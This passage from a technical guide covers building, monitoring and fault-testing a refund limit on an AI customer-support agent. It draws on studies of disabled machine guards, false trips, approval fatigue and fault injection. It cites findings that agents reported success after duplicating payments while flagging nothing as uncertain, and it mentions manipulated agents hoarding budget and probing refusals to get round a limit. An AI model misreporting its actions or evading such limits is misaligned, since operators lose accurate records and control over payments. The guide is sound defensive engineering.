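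A refund limit interrupts people far less often than prompts do, because a session with one or two refunds never reaches it. These figures probably overstate the pressure to disable a limit that counts correctly, and are more relevant to one that often stops work by mistake.

### Defeated guards on machines

The most detailed evidence of people disabling protections comes from factories. In *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) used two surveys to study metalworking companies for Germany's accident insurers. A typical guard is a door with a switch that stops the machine when the door opens, and a worker can defeat it by bridging the switch. In the first survey, 940 people, about two-thirds of them inspectors or safety specialists, estimated how common bypassing was. In the second, inspectors recorded details of 202 cases and asked the machines'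 operators for their reasons.

On average, the respondents estimated that workers had defeated 37% of guards, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006, *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines*). These figures are experts' impressions rather than counts. The 202 cases were ones that inspectors noticed or heard about, so they are better evidence of why people defeat guards than of how often they do.

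The full report, available from DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, describes those cases. Defeating a guard took about 12 minutes on average. About a quarter of the operators said it made their work faster, and a similar share wanted a better view of the work. Where workers had defeated a guard for automatic running or set-up, 30% to 40% of the machines offered no safe way to do that job with the guard in place. Workers who defeated a guard for one task often left it that way, and in 69% of cases it was still off when the machine went back to automatic running. Inspectors rated the resulting danger 4.2 on a six-point scale, but operators, who had usually seen nothing go wrong, rated it 2.5.

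DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a later survey, conducted between 2020 and 2022, of 839 people, mostly safety professionals. They estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27% of machines. This doesn't show an improvement, because the earlier survey asked about guards in metalworking and the later one about machines in all industries. The later estimate for wood and metal companies alone was 40%. The estimate was 33% in companies where managers tolerated the practice and 23% where they didn't.

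### False trips in process plants

Chemical plants use interlocks, which shut equipment down when a reading becomes dangerous. A false trip is a shutdown when there is no real danger. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, warns that frequent false trips undermine operators' trust and may lead them to bypass the interlock, but gives no measurements of this. Ye also notes that IEC 61511, the industry's safety standard, requires designers to state the highest acceptable rate of false trips for each protective function.

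Plants can have many false trips without operators disabling the protection. *Using Process Historian Data to Understand and Assure Barriers* (Downes and Goteti, 2018) describes six leak detectors at a Honeywell plant that tripped 30 times in five weeks, though tests and inspections found no leaks. Honeywell's engineers looked for a better design, and the paper doesn't mention any bypassing. On another set of interlocks, operators had used the bypass for about 24 hours in three and a half years, less than 0.1% of the time.

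The factory evidence supports the general pattern that people disable a protection when it slows them down, disabling it is easy and the danger seems remote. All three conditions can apply to a refund limit. The percentages don't carry over, because a software setting is easier to change than a machine guard but also easier to protect. Changing a setting takes seconds rather than 12 minutes, and can remove the limit from every session at once. But a shop can deny support staff access to the limiter's settings, whereas a machine's operator has to be near the guard. Software can also log every change and reverse it automatically.

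### Why most stops can be false

Even an accurate limiter can produce mostly false stops, because real overshoots are rare. Suppose a shop runs 10,000 sessions, and in 10 of them the agent would have exceeded its limit. The limiter catches all 10. It also wrongly stops 1% of the other 9,990 sessions, which is about 100. Staff therefore see 110 stops, and 100 of them are false:

| False-stop rate per session | False stops | Real stops | Share of stops that are false |
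|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 10 | 9% |

Staff who handle these stops learn that a refusal usually means a fault in the limiter. They see a customer left waiting after each false stop, but never see the losses that the 10 real stops prevented.

False stops add up over a session, as failed checks do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. At that rate, a session with 200 actions would have a 55% chance of at least one false stop. To keep false stops to 1% of sessions with 10 refunds each, the shop needs a false-stop rate of about 0.1% per refund.

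When an action has to pass several separate limits, their rates of mistaken refusal add up. Ye's formula for two identical sensors, either of which can shut down the equipment, gives twice the false-trip rate of one sensor. Similarly, if a refund has to pass limits for the session, the customer and the company, any one of them can refuse it by mistake.

Some refusals are correct but still block legitimate work. If a wholesale customer loses 12 parcels, the limiter correctly refuses the eleventh refund, but the customer is still owed the money. When this happens often, the limit is too low, and counting more accurately won't fix that.

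### Trace each false stop to its cause

The limiter should save the ledger's totals with every refusal. If the totals are 7 spent, 1 reserved and 2 unknown, missing replies probably caused the refusal, and raising the limit would only hide the problem.

| Cause | What the records show | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reservation | Reserved amounts that shrink greatly at settlement | Estimate costs more closely |
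| Idle allowances | Free units at one worker while another refuses | Move units, or use one shared ledger |
| Double counting | More reserved units than claim records | Give each ledger update an identifier |
| Unknown outcomes | Units that have been unknown for hours or days | Repeat the request with its saved key, or ask the payment service |
| Outages | A refusal without any totals | Pause and retry before refusing |

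Over-reservation affects limits on money and tokens more than it affects limits on the number of refunds. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's purchasing simulation, agents could spend only 5% of the value they proposed when charges were four times too high. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also warn that a manipulated agent can reserve units it doesn't need to block other agents, which is another reason to cap each agent's reservations.

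### Record before refusing

A shop can find many of these faults in a trial period, during which the limiter lets all refunds through but records the ones it would have refused. Staff then check each recorded refund. The ledger has to keep counting past 10 during the trial, so the database constraint needs a higher ceiling. A ceiling of 20 allows this and still provides some protection.

If *n* trial sessions pass without a false stop, the true rate of false stops is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The shop therefore needs about 3,000 sessions without a false stop to support a claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 will have one. At the rate in the example, those sessions would include about three real overshoots, which the trial would allow up to the higher ceiling.

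A trial also doesn't show how the agent reacts to a refusal, and a busy team may never end the trial. The shop should set a date on which enforcement starts automatically.

### Explain each refusal

A refusal is less disruptive if the agent can still do something useful. Xu and colleagues tested this with CapLease on 100 tasks in which an attacker tried to make the agent take an unauthorised action. Agents safely completed 9 tasks at first, 37 when refusals included a structured reason, and 55 when the agents used that reason to make a new plan. In a separate set of 35 tasks, no unsafe action got through with any form of refusal, so the explanations didn't weaken the protection there.

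The test shows that a bare refusal can waste work that an agent could otherwise finish. However, these tasks involved attacks, not limits that had run out, and the test didn't measure whether operators left the protection on.

Anthropic also returns a reason when its check blocks an action, and instructs the model to look for a safer approach and not try to get around the block. A false block then usually requires one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands control to a person.

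The limiter only needs to return "limit reached" or "no unit free at present" to a support agent, because making a new plan won't help once the limit is exhausted. It should keep the totals in a log for staff, since a manipulated agent could use more detail to find a way around the limit.

### Give exceptions their own budget

The wholesale customer with 12 lost parcels needs two more refunds than the limit allows. Staff can pay them by hand, which the specification permits. If that is too slow, a manager can approve an exception with these terms:

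- It covers two named claims, each up to a stated amount.
- It expires after an hour.
- The log records who approved it and why.
- Both refunds count against a separate exception budget, such as 20 per day for the whole company.

The session's ordinary limit stays at 10. The company can then state the most its agents could pay, including exceptions:

> refunds ≤ ordinary limits + exception budget

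Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested exceptions of this kind in the same simulation. After the burst had used up the day's budget, an authority that could approve up to 50 more actions restored 93% of later work, but added $75,000 of possible loss to the $250,000 tolerance. Their count of overruns excludes approved losses, so anyone who copies the method should report the ordinary and exceptional totals together.

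Narrow exceptions are practical only if they are as easy to choose as broad ones. The tool in *Options, Not Clicks* suggests a specific boundary for each permission, such as one folder. In a study of only 16 people, participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with the tool as with ordinary prompts. Permanent "always allow" choices reduce interruptions, but they silently widen what the agent may do, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out.

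An expiry time on a bypass fails if people have an easier bypass without one. AIChE's *A safety device can't protect you if it is bypassed!* (2025) describes a furnace at a Dutch refinery with an interlock that shut off the burners when too little liquid flowed through the tubes. The company had added a bypass that ended automatically after five minutes, but kept the old bypass switches, which had no timer. Operators thought five minutes was too short, so they used the old switches and skipped the approval procedure. In August 2017, the flow stopped while the interlock was bypassed. A tube overheated and burst, and more than 100 tonnes of flammable liquid burned. Nobody was hurt, but the unit was out of service for about a year.

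The refinery's technical staff later concluded that five minutes had been enough. They also locked the switches that had no timers and gave supervisors the keys. The shop's equivalent of these switches is the setting that changes the limit. Support managers shouldn't be able to edit it, and any change should need a second person's approval. If someone switches the limit off, the limiter should restore it automatically after a set time.

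### When exceptions replace the limit

Easy exceptions can make a limit meaningless. If a manager approves every request, the agent can make as many refunds as it asks for.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how people use rules that they set themselves. In the study, 113 participants without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of them outside its task. One group set a rule in advance for each type of action: allow, ask or never. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 out-of-task actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. The group's rate of blocking out-of-task actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve each action separately.

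Repeated requests also make approvers less careful. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 14% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a shop manager would. Still, even 17% is too low for the shop to rely on a manager's attention alone.

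The objection is therefore right about exceptions that need only an approval. It is much weaker against exceptions with a fixed budget, because the limiter refuses the twenty-first exception of the day even if a manager approves it. Allowing no exceptions is also dangerous, as with the machines that had no safe way to do the job. If the exception budget runs out every week, the shop should review the limit and, if necessary, raise it openly, because refilling the budget on request would bring back the original problem.

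### What to watch

The shop can calculate most of these measures from the limiter's logs. The warning levels are examples, to adjust after the trial period.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time disabled | Hours without enforcement ÷ hours in which agents ran | Above 0.1%, or any period without an end time |
| Refunds while disabled | Refunds paid during those hours | Any that nobody has reviewed |
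| False-stop rate | Sessions with a false stop ÷ all sessions | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| Share of stops that are false | False stops ÷ all stops | Above half |
| Exceptions | Number requested, share approved and budget used | Nearly all approved, or the budget often runs out |
| Changes to the limit | Number, size and who made them | Repeated increases without a stated reason |
| Age of unknown units | Time since the first attempt | More than 24 hours |
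| Refunds outside the ledger | The payment service's total minus the ledger's confirmed refunds | A rise after the limit becomes stricter |

Time disabled should include trial periods, outages in which the harness fails open, and any period when the limit is too high for any session to reach. The number of refunds paid in that time is just as important, because an hour without a limit matters more during a busy sale than at night.

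The last row can show that people are avoiding the limit without switching it off, for example by paying customers by hand or through another tool. Some of those payments will be legitimate, so staff need to check the reasons before they treat a rise as a problem.

The specification allows false stops but sets no limit on how many. Following the practice in IEC 61511, the shop can set a maximum rate, such as one false stop per 1,000 sessions, and make someone responsible for fixing the cause when the rate exceeds it.

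## Test the limit with injected faults

Normal operation seldom shows how a limiter behaves when a reply gets lost or a process dies at the worst moment. The shop can use fault injection, which means causing these events on purpose in a test environment. Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* cites a 2014 study of distributed systems, which found that mishandled non-fatal errors had triggered 92% of the catastrophic failures.

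### Count what the payment service did

The shop has to check each test's result against the payment service's own list of refunds. The agent's report is unreliable, because Li's agents usually reported success after duplicating an effect. In 80% of those episodes, they also listed no action as uncertain. The limiter's ledger can't be used either, because it is part of what the shop is testing. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) likewise judges each run by the stored state of the service behind the tool and ignores the agent's final message.

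For most tests, the shop needs a fake payment service, a small program that accepts idempotency keys and records the claim, key and time of every refund. It can also hold a request, drop a reply or process a delivery twice. The shop should also use the payment company's test account to check that the real service treats repeated keys the same way.

The fake service should log every fault it injects, because a test passes easily if the fault never happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (a different Xu from the one behind CapLease), ran 500 trials with lost or delayed replies on each of two computers. Xu couldn't confirm from the logs that the faults had occurred, so he or she counted all these trials as unknown and ran a new set with better logging.

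A script can replace the model in most tests, so every run makes the same calls. Xu recorded 96 model responses and replayed them in every trial. The shop can run fewer tests with the real model, which may reword or repeat calls in ways the script doesn't.

After each run, a separate program compares the ledger with the service's list:

1. The service never made more than 10 refunds.
2. It never paid a claim twice.
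3. At every moment, the number of refunds made was at most spent + reserved + unknown.
4. After recovery, the ledger's spent total equals the number of refunds made.

Zhu and Wang wrote their checking program without reusing any code from the system under test, which makes it less likely that the same mistake appears in both. The program checks every saved state, so it can also catch a violation that later disappears.

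### The faults and the expected results

The tests should use partial refunds, because a payment service rejects a second full refund, and that rejection would hide a missing key. Xu's results show this effect in three simple systems with no protection against repetition. Each system duplicated an action in 66 of 100 trials with a lost or delayed reply. The other 34 trials all used an action that the receiving service refuses to carry out twice.

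| Fault | How to cause it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel burst | After 8 refunds, release four calls for different claims together | Two refunds and two refusals |
| Lost reply | Pay the refund and drop the reply | The harness resends with the same key; one refund, one unit |
| Late commit | Hold the request until well after the harness times out, then pay | The unit stays in the count throughout |
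| Redelivery | Deliver one request to the service twice | One refund, one unit |
| Crash | Kill the harness just before and just after each ledger write: reserving, recording the send time and settling | The new process completes the refund; one refund, one unit |
| Restored checkpoint | Save a checkpoint after 5 refunds, make 3 more, then restore it three times | The ledger stays at 8, and repeated claims return their saved results |
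| Database failover | Kill the primary just after it confirms the tenth reservation | The replacement shows 10, or the limiter refuses refunds until staff repair the ledger |
| Partition | Cut one worker off from the others | The worker uses only its own allowance, then refuses |
| Expired lease | Pause a worker until another has received its unit, then resume it | The gateway rejects the late request |
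| Unreachable limiter | Block access to the ledger for an hour | At most two refunds, from the allowance set aside; other requests wait or go to staff |

The checkpoint test restores three times because each restore can add another duplicate, as Zheng and colleagues point out.

An ordinary test may miss the race between parallel calls, because it happens only when the calls overlap in a particular way. Brooker and Desai describe deterministic simulation, which runs the whole system on a single thread and controls the timing and the order of messages. A tester can use it to make all four calls read the count before any of them changes it.

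In each run, after the fault ends, the script should keep requesting refunds for new claims until the limiter refuses one. The service's list should then show exactly 10 refunds. A higher count means the limiter allowed an overshoot, and a lower count means there was a false stop, unless the missing units belong to requests whose outcome nobody can establish. Without this step, a limiter that refused every refund would pass every test in the table. The shop should also run the script with no fault.

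### A late payment after nine refunds

The first worked case tests a late commit when one unit of the limit remains. The fake service accepts the refund for claim A but waits ten minutes before committing it.

| Minute | Event | Spent | Reserved | Unknown | Refunds on the service's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The limiter reserves a unit for claim A, and the harness sends the request | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
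| 1 | The harness times out | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | The harness sends the same key again, and the service replies that the request is still in progress | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | The agent requests a refund for claim B, and the limiter refuses because no unit is free | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | The service pays claim A | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 11 | The harness sends the same key again and receives the saved reply | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

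The limiter passes because there were 10 refunds, no claim received two, and the ledger always covered every refund. Refusing claim B was correct because claim A used the last unit.

If the limiter instead freed the unit after the timeout, it would admit claim B at minute 3. At minute 10, the service's list would then show 11 refunds, while the ledger still showed 10. An auditor who read only the ledger would pass this limiter, and so would a test that ended at minute 9. The limiter can be judged only after every request in progress has finished. Li's simulator ensures this by completing all such requests at the end of each episode.

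### A crash during four parallel calls

The second case combines a burst, a crash and a restored checkpoint. The session has made 8 refunds.

1. The harness saves a checkpoint, and the script releases calls for claims A, B, C and D.
2. The limiter admits A and B and refuses C and D. The ledger shows 8 spent and 2 reserved.
3. The service pays A and B. The test kills the harness before it settles either refund.
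4. A new process finds two reservations with send times, marks them unknown and sends both requests again with their saved keys. The service returns the saved replies, and the ledger moves to 10 spent.
5. The run resumes from the checkpoint and repeats all four calls. A and B get their saved results, and the limiter refuses C and D again.

Comparing the number of refunds with the number of claims helps to locate a fault:

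| Refunds | Claims paid | Ledger | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 spent | Pass |
| 12 | 10 | 10 spent | Fail: the restart lost or changed the keys, so A and B received two refunds each |
| 12 | 12 | 10 spent | Fail: the restart took the count back to 8, so C and D also received refunds |
| 10 | 10 | 8 spent, 2 unknown | Fail: the limit held, but recovery didn't settle the refunds |

A test that checks only for duplicates would miss the failure in the last row. Xu produced it by removing the step in which the full system queries the receiving service after a crash to find out what happened. The system still made no duplicates in 200 trials. But in all 100 trials where the crash came between the action and the ledger's record of it, the system couldn't determine whether the action had happened. With the step restored, it could every time. In the shop, the same fault would leave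 staff unable to tell two customers whether they had been paid.

### Make sure the tests can fail

A clean result means little if the test couldn't have detected the fault. The shop should run the same tests on limiters that it has broken on purpose. For example, the parallel burst should catch a limiter that updates the count without checking the limit, the late commit should catch one that frees units after a timeout, and the lost reply should catch one that creates a new key for each attempt.

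Xu and colleagues included a control of this kind when they tested CapLease. They killed and restarted its processes in 12,000 schedules that covered twelve failure points. When the receiving tool honoured keys, no used permission became valid again, and no action happened more often than its approval allowed. For the control, they used a receiving tool that ignored keys. Duplicates appeared when a crash came after the action but before its receipt, which shows that the test could detect them.

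Xu and colleagues also tested simultaneous requests. For each of 282 actions, eight workers competed to use one approval, and CapLease never let through more than one use. It also passed tests in which one thread withdrew an approval while another tried to use it. To check whether CapLease blocked legitimate actions, they tried 1,128 legitimate combinations of an action and a number of permitted uses. CapLease allowed every permitted use, so it hadn't passed the other tests simply by refusing work.

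### Check the design as well as the program

Unlike fault injection, which tries particular sequences of events, model checking tries all of them, but on a simplified description of the system. A program called a model checker starts from the initial state, follows every possible next step, and checks the rules in each state it reaches. If a state breaks a rule, the checker prints the steps that led there, which often makes the bug easy to understand.

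Zhu and Wang described their protocol in TLA+, a language for specifying how systems behave. Their main model had two units of budget and two actors, and included timeouts, late effects, crashes and restarts. The checker explored all 16,592 distinct states and found no violation. A second model, with four units and only 21 states, covered splitting and merging budgets.

They then broke the design in two ways. In one version, a timeout freed the unit. Running a JavaScript copy of the main model revealed a wrongly freed unit after three steps and a payment without a unit to cover it after five, and the TLA+ model also revealed the error. The other version accepted outdated ownership records when it merged budgets and didn't check whether they overlapped, so four units turned into eight. Because this version removed two checks at once, it doesn't show whether either check is sufficient by itself.

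A bounded check like this proves the rules only for the sizes and events in the model. It doesn't cover 10 refunds and four parallel calls, or a fault the designer left out. The main model also gives each unit exactly one location by definition, so checking it could never reveal a unit in two places. Zhu and Wang's written proof covers budgets of any size, but it depends on the nine assumptions described earlier. Neither the check nor the proof shows that a programmer has implemented the design correctly.

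To test working code, Zhu and Wang built a small version with two processes, one for the ledger and one for the gateway, each with its own database. They ran ten cases and killed a process nine times in total, mostly just before or after a write to storage. Their checking program found no violations in the ten cases, and it flagged a version that freed units after a timeout. The cases follow fixed scripts, so they show that the code recovers at those points but don't measure how often it would fail in use.

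According to Brooker and Desai, AWS uses a tool called PObserve to check that the events in a system's logs, from tests or live operation, are allowed by its formal design. The shop can similarly replay the ledger's log and check after each entry that spent + reserved + unknown is at most 10.

### What a clean result shows

The 3/*n* rule from the trial period applies to fault tests too. If the limiter fails in a share *p* of independent runs, the chance that *n* runs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a result 5% of the time:

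> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for *n* above 30. For the limiter, 300 clean runs put the failure rate below about 1%, but a bug that appears once in 1,000 runs would still have a 74% chance of not appearing in those 300.

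The result applies only to the faults in the test. If the shop spreads 300 runs evenly over the ten faults in the table, each fault gets 30 runs, which is only enough to show that its failure rate is below about 10%. To show a rate below 1% for every fault, the shop needs 3,000 runs. CapLease's 12,000 schedules average 1,000 for each failure point, which would put the failure rate at each point below about 0.3% if the schedules were independent.

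Test trials are often not independent, which makes the results less certain than the number of trials suggests. Xu's full system wrongly blocked none of 1,000 permitted actions on either computer, which suggests a false-stop rate below 0.3%. But the 1,000 trials reused six cases. If the result depends mainly on the case, the sample size is closer to six, and the same calculation allows a rate of up to 39%. Li made a similar correction because episodes based on the same task tend to end alike. Three models never duplicated an action after faults that a lookup could resolve, such as a lost reply, but Li puts the upper bound on each model's duplication rate at 9%.

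Repeating a test adds no information if nothing in it varies, so a script that kills the harness between the same two writes each time needs only one run. The shop should instead repeat tests whose outcome can change, such as parallel calls with random timing or runs with the real model, and vary the claims, amounts and delays between runs.
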